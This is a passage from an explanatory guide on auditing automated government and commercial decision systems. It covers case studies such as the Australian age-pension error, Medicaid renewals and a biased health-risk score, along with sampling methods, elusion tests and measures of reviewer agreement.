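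The programme is unlikely to have missed these overpayments by chance. In the three years to June 2024 it sampled about 3,600 age pensioners a year. If only a tenth of the 26,409 overpayments were running in any given year, a random sample of that size would include three or four of them on average, and several years of samples would be very unlikely to miss them all. This calculation is rough, because the programme weights its sample and may have used other sample sizes in earlier years. Still, reviewers probably opened some of the affected files without seeing the error.

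The agency's own review of the error, finished in January 2025, points to a likely reason. The agency trained staff to trust the system's calculations and gave them little training in manual calculation, and nobody independently recalculated payments on a large scale. If reviewers confirmed a pensioner's circumstances but let the same system work out the rate, their audit would have tested only part of the decision, and the system could have repeated the omission.

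An internal audit had found the underlying weakness in August 2019, three months after the first known incident. It warned that the agency lacked sufficient means of finding errors in existing systems and relied on staff, helpdesk queries and complaints. Pensioners who are overpaid are unlikely to notice, because few of them can check the calculation and the error doesn't leave them short of money. People notice a stopped payment much sooner, as in Australia's unlawful payment cancellations (see "Turning audit findings into changes in oversight"). Despite the audit, the agency assured the department responsible for the pension in its annual statements for 2021–22 to 2023–24 that controls were in place and working effectively.

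The agency could have caught the error in 2010 with a fairly simple comparison of records, by listing everyone whose old benefit record included superannuation but whose new pension record did not. Its plan for the update called for close monitoring of transfers in the first few weeks and rigorous regression testing, which means running existing cases through the changed software to check that results change only where they should. The agency later concluded in a review that the regression testing had been insufficient.

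The age pension's rules exist only in the system's source code. The agency has agreed to write them down and to check the rates the system calculates. A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into the pension's administration in April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Inquiry into the administration of the Age Pension*, 2026).

### The rule tests the wrong unit: Medicaid renewals

Medicaid is American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The states run it under federal rules and periodically check who still qualifies. They must first try to renew each person's coverage automatically using available data, such as wage records. If that fails, they send the person a form.

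States have to assess each family member separately, because children often qualify at higher incomes than their parents. Suppose a state covers parents in families earning up to $30,000 and children in families earning up to $45,000, and a mother with two children earns $38,000. The software should renew the children automatically and ask for more information only about the mother. In many states, it instead treated the family as one unit. Because the mother could not be renewed automatically, the whole family had to be renewed by form, and all three lost their insurance if the form was not returned.

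The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) wrote to every state about this fault on 30 August 2023. CMS (2023) told states that had it to pause the affected terminations, restore coverage, add a temporary safeguard and repair their systems.

For a child in such a family, the log recorded a procedural reason for the termination, such as a form that had not come back. The reason was accurate and very common. By late August the states had removed more than 5.5 million people from Medicaid, 74% of them (about 4.1 million) for procedural reasons, according to figures from the research organisation KFF in Disability Scoop's *Feds Warn Medicaid Programs Against Wrongly Dropping Beneficiaries*. Nearly 500,000 people were due to regain coverage, according to the federal announcement in Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be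 Reinstated*. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period, but together they suggest that roughly one in eight procedural terminations was wrong in this way.

Some systems did not keep the data that would have shown the problem. *Individual/household determinations*, a guide from the US Digital Service (a federal technology team), lists several warning signs. One is that data on automatic renewals exist only for the whole case or account, so a child has no separate result. Another is that the software applies the lowest income limit to everyone in the household.

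The digital service first noticed the fault while giving several states technical help. By September, 29 states had reported it. America's Essential Hospitals, an association of hospitals, put the number at 30. Both figures rely on the states' reports about their own systems. When the news broke, Joan Alker of Georgetown University told the Associated Press (2023) that the fault probably involved at least half the states and might affect millions of children. She was right about the number of states, but fewer people had already lost coverage than she had estimated would be affected. Her estimate may have included children whose renewals were still to come.

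It is harder to establish how long the fault had existed. The states had not run regular eligibility checks for several years because of the pandemic, so a wrong rule could have been in their software all that time without anyone losing their insurance. The known harm began when checks resumed in 2023, and in September of that year a CMS official said repairs might take several months.

Complaints were an unreliable warning. A parent might learn only at the doctor's office that the family had lost its health coverage, and would then be told that the family had not returned a form, so many would presumably have blamed themselves rather than complained.

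The digital service proposed a check that states could run before each month's renewals. The state copies its live data into a test environment, runs the renewals there, and uses a script to find people the software would wrongly remove. It then renews those people in the real system before the real run. This works because the script applies the correct rule separately from the main software. But a state that believed renewals should be decided by household would have written the same mistake into its script.

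Learned models can have a similar fault when developers choose the wrong quantity to predict, as with a health-risk score that predicted cost (see "Deciding whether a sampled decision was right").

### Who found the faults, and what each method can detect

As far as the published accounts show, none of the four faults was first found by a planned audit. Patients' questions led a technician to the lost medical orders. Individual incidents exposed the pension error, and technical helpers spotted the Medicaid rule. New Zealand's agency came across a single visa, which prompted a wider search.

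Audits mattered more after the failures had been discovered. The veterans' watchdog showed that the queue was still filling up after managers had declared the work complete, and Australia's national auditors publicly explained why an error had lasted so long. But this record probably overstates how well staff and complaints catch failures. A silent failure that nobody notices is never documented, and most organisations rarely go back to the cases where such failures would be easiest to find.

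Several of the log checks described above follow general rules that an office can adopt before it suspects any particular fault. Every required step must be logged before the outcome. Every queue must have an owner and a maximum waiting time. Information on a person's record before a transfer must still be there afterwards. These rules could have caught the New Zealand, veterans' and pension faults, but they would not have caught the Medicaid fault or the claims office's 1,000 misrouted claims, because detecting those requires working out the correct decision.

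The table assumes that auditors open the source documents and work out the correct result without using the system's own calculation.

| Type of failure | Routine logs | Complaints | Audits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A required step is skipped (ADEPT) | Can detect it reliably if a check looks for the step before every approval | Unlikely to detect it when the person gets what they asked for | Can detect it in any sampled case, but a small random sample may contain none |
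| A hand-off is dropped (unknown queue) | Can detect it if someone watches every queue, including those for undeliverable items; totals still balance | Can detect it within days if people are expecting an appointment; others may never ask | Can detect it by following orders from the clinician onwards, but not by sampling the orders a clinic received |
| A wrong calculation is trusted (age pension) | Can detect missing data by comparing old and new records; totals are too coarse | Unlikely to detect overpayments; somewhat more likely to detect underpayments | Can detect it if auditors recalculate the amount themselves |
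| A rule tests the wrong unit (Medicaid) | Can detect it only with individual data and a separately written version of the rule | Can detect some cases, though the stated reason looks valid | Can detect it by applying the law to each person |
| Two misroutings cancel out (claims office) | Cannot detect the wrongly closed claims | Can detect only the closures that claimants challenge | Can detect it if the sample includes closed claims |

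## Choosing which cases to audit

Auditors can find errors only in the cases they choose from. If the claims office gives them a list of approved claims, they could examine every claim on it and still not find one that was wrongly closed. So they need to check which cases the list contains before deciding how many to examine.

### Counting the cases before sampling them

Auditors should start by comparing the software's list of cases with an outside count, such as the web server's record of uploads or the post room's tally of envelopes. The office can run the same check on its logs.

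Suppose the web server recorded 100,300 completed uploads in a year when the software recorded 100,000 outcomes. The auditors check the 300 unmatched uploads and find that 250 are duplicates. The other 50 came from people who applied and never received an outcome. No sample from the software's list, however large, would have included them. The auditors can examine all 50 cases, and could sample a larger group separately.

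American unemployment insurance has a similar check. Each week, states draw random samples of paid and denied claims, and independent state investigators check whether each decision was right. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), the department compares total payments in the population each state sampled from with the total the state reported separately. If the two differ by more than a set limit, the published results carry a warning that the sample did not cover all the benefits paid. This catches a faulty list of payments, but not an application lost before anyone decided it, because both totals include only money paid out.

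The list also has to use the right unit. In the Medicaid case, auditors who sampled households would have seen that a form had not been returned, but they would have had to sample individual people to see that a child still qualified.

### Why set-aside cases need their own sample

Set-aside cases are those the system closed, screened out or declined to pass on, and normally nobody looks at them again. They are often a small share of the total, so a random sample of all cases contains few of them. A random sample of 500 claims from the claims office would include about 350 approvals, 100 reviewed claims and only 50 closures. If 5% of closures are wrong, the sample would contain two or three wrong closures on average, and there is about an 8% chance that it would contain none.

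To get 400 closures this way, the office would have to sample about 4,000 claims. Reviewing them at 45 minutes each would take 3,000 hours. Reviewing 400 claims drawn directly from the closed pile would take 300 hours.

The unemployment programme samples its denials directly. Most states examine 480 payments a year, and the ten smallest examine 360. Every state also examines 150 of each type of denial: monetary (the person had earned too little), separation (the person left the job for a reason that rules out benefits) and non-separation (any other reason, such as not looking for work). The U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* dates the first payment data to January 1988 and the start of denial sampling to August 2001. For more than 13 years, the programme could estimate how much money states paid out wrongly but not how many people they wrongly denied.

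SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, also measures errors in denials, terminations and suspensions separately from payment errors. In the 2023 fiscal year, 44.5% of these cases had an error, according to the federal Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. But the decision was wrong in only 17% of cases. Many of the other errors involved unclear notices, missed deadlines or skipped procedures. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice counts as an error even if the denial was correct. An error rate for such cases can therefore mislead unless it is clear whether it counts only wrong decisions or any fault in the file. A bad notice still matters, since it may leave someone unaware that they can appeal.

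### Random, stratified and risk-targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in the whole population. In a stratified sample, auditors divide the cases into groups and draw at random from each. They can then estimate the error rate in each group, and in the whole population if they weight each group's rate by the group's size.

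Forgetting the weights is an easy mistake. Suppose the auditors examine 400 closed claims and find 20 that should have gone to a reviewer, then examine 600 automatic approvals and find 3. Pooling the samples gives 23 errors in 1,000, or 2.3%. But closures make up 40% of the sample and only an eighth of the 80,000 claims in the two groups. The weighted rate is

(10,000 × 0.05 + 70,000 × 0.005) / 80,000 = 850 / 80,000 = 1.1%,

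which is less than half the pooled figure.

Stratifying also lets auditors sample more cases where they suspect problems. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), for example, included extra hypertension claims (see "A full audit example: automated death-benefit decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs").

In a risk-targeted sample, auditors pick the cases that seem most likely to be wrong. This usually finds the most errors per hour of work, so it suits audits meant to correct mistakes. But the sample's error rate describes only the targeted cases. Suppose auditors examine the 1,000 closures with the software's lowest confidence scores and find 200 wrong, a rate of 20%. Applying that rate to all 10,000 closures would suggest 2,000 errors, but the true number could easily be a quarter of that.

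Auditors who check only the cases that a system flagged also miss every case that it should have flagged but did not. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing labels that AI assigns to records such as job adverts, calls this the common practice and recommends sampling flagged and unflagged records separately. When there are too many records for a person to read, the paper recommends reading all those that the AI flagged or marked as ambiguous, all those where another field conflicts with the AI's label, and a random sample of the rest.

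*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise version of such a mixed design. An expert checks every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and checks each of the others with a small probability, γ. Each error found is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability that the expert would have checked that case. The paper's audits take place before a decision takes effect, but the same weighting works on past cases.

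Suppose the claims office's auditors examine all 1,000 low-confidence closures and a random 5% of the other 9,000.

| Closures | Number | Examined | Wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Higher confidence | 9,000 | 450 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,450 | 215 | | 500 |

The raw rate is 215 in 1,450, or about 15%, while the weighted estimate is 5%. In this example, the software had high confidence in most of the wrong closures. That is plausible for a fault like the unread attachment, which does not lower the software's confidence.

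In the method Gibbs and colleagues describe, the threshold also moves as errors come in, to keep the share of errors that never reach the expert near a chosen target. They prove that the gap between the target and the actual share is at most (1/η + 1/γ)/*n*, where η controls how fast the threshold moves, γ is the spot-check rate, and *n* is the expected number of errors. The proof holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more checking. The bound is weak when few errors are expected. With 5% spot checks, the 1/γ term alone contributes 4 percentage points if there are 500 errors, and 40 points if there are 50.

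### Selective labels: what tax audits can and cannot show

An organisation often learns whether a decision was right only for the cases it acted on. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, following earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, so the court's records cannot show how many it could safely have released.

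An automated system's decisions can determine which cases have outcomes to audit. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines firms that let automated tests decide which software changes to release without a live experiment. These firms then have live results only for the changes that still go to an experiment, and those results can look unchanged even if the automated tests have stopped predicting real outcomes. The paper proposes sending a random fraction of the other changes to a live experiment too.

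Tax is probably the best place to see the difference that random selection makes, because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both targeted and random audits. Its operational audits target returns that a statistical model, a simple rule or a tip marks as suspicious. Its research audits examine a stratified random sample of returns almost line by line. For *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) had access to 71,900 research audits from 2010 to 2014 and 791,900 operational audits from 2014 alone.

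The operational set is eleven times as large, but it cannot show how common misreporting is, because the IRS already had reason to suspect those taxpayers. It mostly reflects whom the IRS chose to audit. In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than everyone except people earning nearly $1 million. But in the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rose fairly steadily with income.

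Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested each approach in a simulation. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, chose 600 tax returns a year by different methods, and compared each method's estimate of average misreporting with the true average.

| How the simulation chose returns | Tax recovered | Audits that changed nothing | Average gap between estimate and truth | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) |
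| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7 points |
| Highest predicted misreporting | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8 points |
| At random within risk bands | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0 points |

Choosing the returns with the highest predicted misreporting recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection, but its estimate was off by 16.4% on average, even though the method used a model to fill in the returns that nobody had audited. Its estimates also varied least, so an official who judged the three methods only by consistency would have trusted the worst one. The third method gives riskier bands a higher chance of selection and records those chances, so the researchers can apply the same kind of weighting as Gibbs and colleagues. It recovers nearly as much tax and is right on average, but any single estimate can be far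 off.

The share of real operational audits of individuals that end in no change seems to be much lower than either figure in the simulation. The Tax Policy Center's *Too Many IRS Audits of Big Businesses Result In No Change* puts the average at 11%, though this is not directly comparable with the simulated figures.

Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes these taxpayers as "guinea pigs" who often pay for professional help, and proposes compensating them. Random audits in a claims office burden claimants less, because auditors can do most of their work from files the office already holds.

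The IRS has cut its research sample from about 14,000 returns a year to about 4,000 and has begun to use AI models to choose the returns, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). For tax year 2021, 1,500 of the returns came from a sample in which every return had some chance of selection, and 2,500 came from a sample that targeted large changes in tax. The IRS can still use the smaller research sample to estimate misreporting across the population, but estimates for particular groups are much less precise. The number of sampled returns claiming a tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which, all else equal, more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

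Random selection does not help when auditors miss errors in the cases they examine. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports an IRS estimate that its examiners fail to detect nearly half of individual underreporting (see "Deciding whether a sampled decision was right").

### How many cases to examine

The right number depends on whether the auditors want to detect a fault or measure it.

For detection, suppose a fault affects a share *p* of cases. The chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditors need that figure to be no more than 0.05, which gives

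*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

If the fault affects 0.5% of cases, *n* is ln(0.05)/ln(0.995), which rounds up to 598 cases. Auditors would need 59 cases for a fault that affects 5%, 299 for one that affects 1%, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the population. For 10,000 closures with 50 errors among them, the exact number is about 580.

Auditors can use the same equation to interpret a clean sample. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation. An error rate at that limit would mean nearly 700 errors among 70,000 approvals, so managers who take a clean sample to mean a clean system may be wrong.

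Measuring how often a fault occurs takes more cases than detecting it. If auditors find one error in 598 cases, they know the fault exists, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9%. *Who Is the Regression About?* describes a pilot of 400 records that turned up only four missed cases. Four were too few for the paper's procedure to give a verdict, and it took a pilot of 1,500 records to decide where to look next.

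A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval. If the auditors find a share *p* of errors in *n* cases, the 95% limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 20 errors in 400 cases, this gives 3.3% to 7.6%.

These formulas all assume that the auditors examine every case they draw. Suppose they cannot find 40 of the 400 files. If they leave those out and find 20 errors in the other 360, the error rate is 5.6%. If every missing file also held an error, the rate would be 60 in 400, or 15%. Files may well go missing for reasons connected with the fault, and replacing them with files that are easier to find hides the problem. The unemployment programme expects states to complete at least 98% of sampled cases, and it adds a note to the published results of any state that falls short.

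### The elusion test

Lawyers have a well-developed method for auditing the documents that a search discards. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the case, and there can be millions to search. Software or keyword searches pick out the documents likely to be relevant and discard the rest. In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that turn out to be relevant is the elusion rate, which Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a software supplier's guide, calls the "error rate of the discard pile".

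Lawyers use it because people are poor judges of what they have missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. But 79% of the documents they did find were relevant, so they could not see a problem from those documents. A reviewer at the claims office is in a similar position, because they cannot tell from a queue full of claims that belong there how many others should have arrived.

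The claims office has two piles that no reviewer sees. With the samples from earlier, the test gives these results.

| Pile | Claims | Examined | Should have gone to a reviewer | Estimated total | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed as incomplete | 10,000 | 400 | 20 | 500 | 330 to 760 |
| Approved automatically | 70,000 | 600 | 3 | 350 | 120 to 1,020 |

The plain random sample of 500 claims would have given a much less precise estimate of wrong closures. If it included 50 closures, 3 of them wrong, the interval would run from about 210 to 1,620 wrong closures.

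The office can now estimate recall, the share of claims needing a reviewer that reached one. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 claims in the review queue belonged there. Then

recall = 12,000 / (12,000 + 500 + 350) = 93%.

Recall is about 96% if both estimates of missed claims are at their lower limits and about 87% if both are at their upper limits. This range is slightly wider than a strict 95% interval, because both estimates would rarely be that far off in the same direction by chance.

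Most of the uncertainty comes from the approvals, where the estimate is based on three errors. If the auditors examined 2,400 approvals and found the same error rate, the interval for approvals would narrow to about 200 to 610. The extra work would take 1,350 hours, and a manager might reasonably decide to spend that time fixing the document reader instead.

An estimate with a wide range can still be good enough. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives a worked example in which an elusion test estimates that a search missed between 60 and 810 documents and had a recall of between 83% and 99%. The article describes this as more than adequate to defend a search in court.

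The test can overestimate recall if it covers only the discarded pile, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns. If the claims office assumed that all 20,000 claims in review belonged there, it would wrongly calculate its recall as 96%. It also needs a sample from the review queue to support the figure of 12,000. It would get the same 96% if it tested the closures but forgot the approvals.

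Even an accurate recall figure covers only part of the workflow, because a claim that reaches a reviewer may still get the wrong decision. Grossman and Cormack multiply the recall rates of the stages. If software passes on 85% of relevant documents and reviewers recognise 85% of those, the whole process finds only 72%.

### Complaints and appeals as a sample

Complaints and appeals make a biased audit sample because people select themselves into it. People are more likely to appeal if they know they can, have time or a lawyer, and stand to gain a lot. Those who received too much money hardly ever appeal. Auditors cannot correct for this with weights because nobody knows each person's chance of appealing.

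An invented example shows how much appeals can distort an estimate of the error rate. Of 1,000 decisions, 60 are wrong. Half of the 60 people with wrong decisions appeal, and so do 60 of the 940 people with correct ones. The appeals body then sees 90 cases and finds 30 of them wrong. The error rate among those cases is 33%, more than five times the true rate of 6%, and the appeals body never sees the other 30 errors.

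A 2026 analysis of American veterans' disability claims raises this difficulty on a large scale. The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, examined reviews that veterans had requested of VA decisions. In December 2021, the VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support, which gathers medical records, searches them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary for the employee who decides the claim. It can also order another medical examination if it finds too little evidence. From this description, the tool sounds more like a set of fixed rules than a learned model.

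KSL reported that the VA counted more than 66,000 evidence-collection errors in the 2021 fiscal year and more than 329,000 in 2026. The share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back rose from about 23% to 35%. The VA tracks these errors only when a veteran appeals, and its published figures do not separate mistakes by software from mistakes by staff.

The VA's press secretary said there was "no evidence to suggest the Automated Decision Support tool is causing errors" and that the number of denials going to this kind of review had quadrupled since 2020. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so more appeals alone could account for roughly three quarters of the increase, although the starting years differ by one. They do not explain why reviewers sent back a larger share, which the press secretary did not address. But the share could rise without any change in quality if, for example, more veterans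 with strong cases had begun to appeal.

Rushed work could also explain the errors. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* reports that the VA cut its backlog from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to around 70,000, and that employees, lawyers and veterans blame the rush for careless decisions. Staff working fast may rely more on an automatic summary, so it could be hard to separate errors caused by the rush from those caused by the summary.

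Some evidence does point to the tool itself. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details in documents. In a 2025 case, the appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service records. These accounts show that the tool makes mistakes, but not how often, or whether staff would make fewer without it.

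A VA official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94%, the highest in two years. That figure comes from a sample of both approved and denied claims, with each medical condition scored separately. As in the invented example, it can be correct even when a third of reviewed decisions are sent back. A single rate for all claims could also hide a problem in the claims the tool handled.

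To find out whether the tool causes errors, auditors could take two random samples of claims for the same medical conditions, one where staff used the tool and one where they didn't, and check the decisions against the original records. Both samples would need to come from periods when staff were under similar pressure. The VA plans to use the tool on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027, which would leave few recent claims handled without it for comparison.

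## Deciding whether a sampled decision was right

Once the claims office's auditors have drawn 400 closed claims, someone has to decide which closures were wrong. Two careful people can disagree about the same file because one has made a mistake or because they are using different standards. The auditors can agree on a standard before they start. They will still make some mistakes, but they can estimate how often.

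### Four standards for one claim

Suppose a claimant uploads a payslip and, as a second attachment, a hospital doctor's letter saying she cannot work. But she recovered early and returned to work before the period she is claiming for. The software finds no medical certificate and closes the claim.

| Standard | What it requires here | Was the closure right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software's specification | Close the claim if the first attachment is not a medical certificate | Yes |
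| The office's written policy | Read every attachment and close the claim if none is a medical certificate | Yes |
| The law | Accept any signed statement from a doctor that the person cannot work | No |
| The real-world outcome | Leave nobody without money they were entitled to | Yes |

The specification is the right standard for a programmer who wants to know whether the software works as designed, but checking against it cannot reveal a bad design. Written policy is easier for reviewers to apply than a statute, but if the policy misstates the law, every decision that follows it will pass the audit. An audit also misses errors in any part of the decision that its checklist leaves out, as with a narrower checklist for automated veterans' claims (see "A full audit example: automated death-benefit decisions at the US Department of Veterans Affairs").

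For a public body, the law is usually the best main standard, because an appeal tribunal would apply it. Applying it takes more expertise, and reviewers will sometimes disagree about what it means. Outcomes matter most to claimants, but a lawful decision can turn out badly. For example, an office that pays a claim because of a convincing forged certificate may have followed every rule.

Auditors can judge a decision against more than one standard, such as the organization's policy and the law. Recording a second verdict might take a few extra minutes once the file is open, and a decision that follows the policy but breaks the law indicates that the policy needs changing.

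### A health score judged by cost and by illness

Developers choose what a learned model predicts, and the model can predict the wrong thing accurately. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

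The model used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The researchers had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
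| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who used cost as the standard would have passed the model, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs. But the model failed when judged by illness, because Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

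The two results are consistent because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

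Illness is also an imperfect standard, because the count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses and probably misses some illness in people who seldom see a doctor. If Black patients had less access to care, these missed diagnoses would tend to hide part of the gap rather than create it. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings at the same score.

The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital that only wanted to save money might have preferred the cost target, but Obermeyer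 and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall costs.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This is good evidence that the choice of target caused most of the problem, but the result came from a test and does not show that hospitals went on to use the revised score.

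An independent evaluation can miss this kind of fault if it uses the developer's standard. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used health-risk models, including this one, and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Deciding the case again

In re-adjudication, a reviewer decides a sampled case from scratch using its source documents. The reviewer should not know the system's answer, because people tend to accept a computer's conclusion even when the file contradicts it (automation bias).

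To hide the software's decision from reviewers, the claims office would have to remove the status field and the closure letter from each file, along with any documents that arrived after the decision. It would also have to mix in claims from the other piles, because a reviewer who knows that all 400 files came from the closed pile already knows what the software decided.

A reviewer who decides a case again using only its file will miss information that was never recorded there. For example, New Zealand's visa platform failed to ask a question about tuberculosis, and a reviewer would have had to compare the form with the immigration rules to notice the omission.

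A second reviewer who works independently can reveal how much the verdicts depend on the person. Suppose two reviewers each read the 400 closures.

| | Second reviewer: right | Second reviewer: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer: right | 370 | 10 |
| First reviewer: wrong | 6 | 14 |

They agree on 384 claims, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But nearly all the closures are right, so two people who marked files at random in these proportions would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

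κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The first reviewer marked 5% of closures wrong and the second marked 6%, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.896. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 30 closures that either reviewer marked wrong, both marked only 14. A third person should settle the other 16, and the office should look at what those cases have in common, since an unclear rule may explain several of them.

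High agreement between reviewers does not make their verdicts correct. If both learned from the same mistaken manual, they will make the same mistakes, and kappa will be high.

### Two reviews of the same 32 employers

Two reviews in New York City, for example, reached different conclusions. The city's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools unless they ensure that a "bias audit" has been done and give the required notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. In a bias audit, an independent auditor compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

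In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one issue of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential issues. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports 32 companies and 17 potential violations, which it says concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

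Both accounts come from firms that advise employers on this law and may gain from stricter enforcement, but they agree on the main figures.

One company could account for several of the 17 issues. The totals also don't indicate whether DCWP's one issue is among the 17, so nobody could calculate kappa from them. They do show that the two teams applied the law very differently. The Comptroller attributed DCWP's low count partly to its staff not using the agency's own Enforcement Workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

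The disagreement may never be fully settled, because DCWP declined to investigate all the potential violations and said only that it might review selected ones. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The sample of 32 companies could not show how widespread non-compliance was, because researchers had listed these companies for having published bias audits. An employer that ignored the law and published nothing would not have been on the list.

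### Recalculation and test cases

When a decision is an amount or a score, auditors can recalculate it from the source documents. They need to do this independently of the live system, because running the figures through it can repeat its mistake, as probably happened with Australia's age-pension error. Recalculation is precise, but it depends on the documents being correct, so it will not detect undeclared income or a payslip filed under the wrong person.

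Judging a sampled decision also requires the information the system had on the day. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child-welfare tool to display wrong risk scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later. Most of the differences that mattered arose because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. Others arose because the cases had changed in the meantime, for example when the county identified a different person as the suspected perpetrator. An auditor who counted every difference as a fault would have blamed the software for some ordinary updates. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not determine what wrong scores it would have produced in other cases.

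Test cases avoid the need to establish the right answer afterwards, because the auditors write each case and know what the decision should be. The claims office could submit a fictitious claim with the medical certificate as the second attachment and see whether the software closed it. This also checks the hand-offs between systems, which a test of the software alone would not cover.

The Comptroller's staff used the method on New York's 311 telephone line, which takes complaints for many city agencies, by calling with complaints about automated hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, most were not logged as complaints about hiring tools, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP could not have found the misrouted calls in its own complaint records, so the low number of complaints it received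 is weak evidence that employers were complying.

Test cases catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. They don't show how common a fault is among real cases unless they include the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. The office also needs a safe way to withdraw test cases before they lead to a payment to a fictitious claimant or take up an appointment that a real person needs.

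### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Even good reviewers sometimes mark a right decision wrong or miss a wrong one. Auditors can correct an error rate for these mistakes if they know the reviewers' sensitivity (the share of wrong decisions marked as wrong) and specificity (the share of right decisions marked as right).

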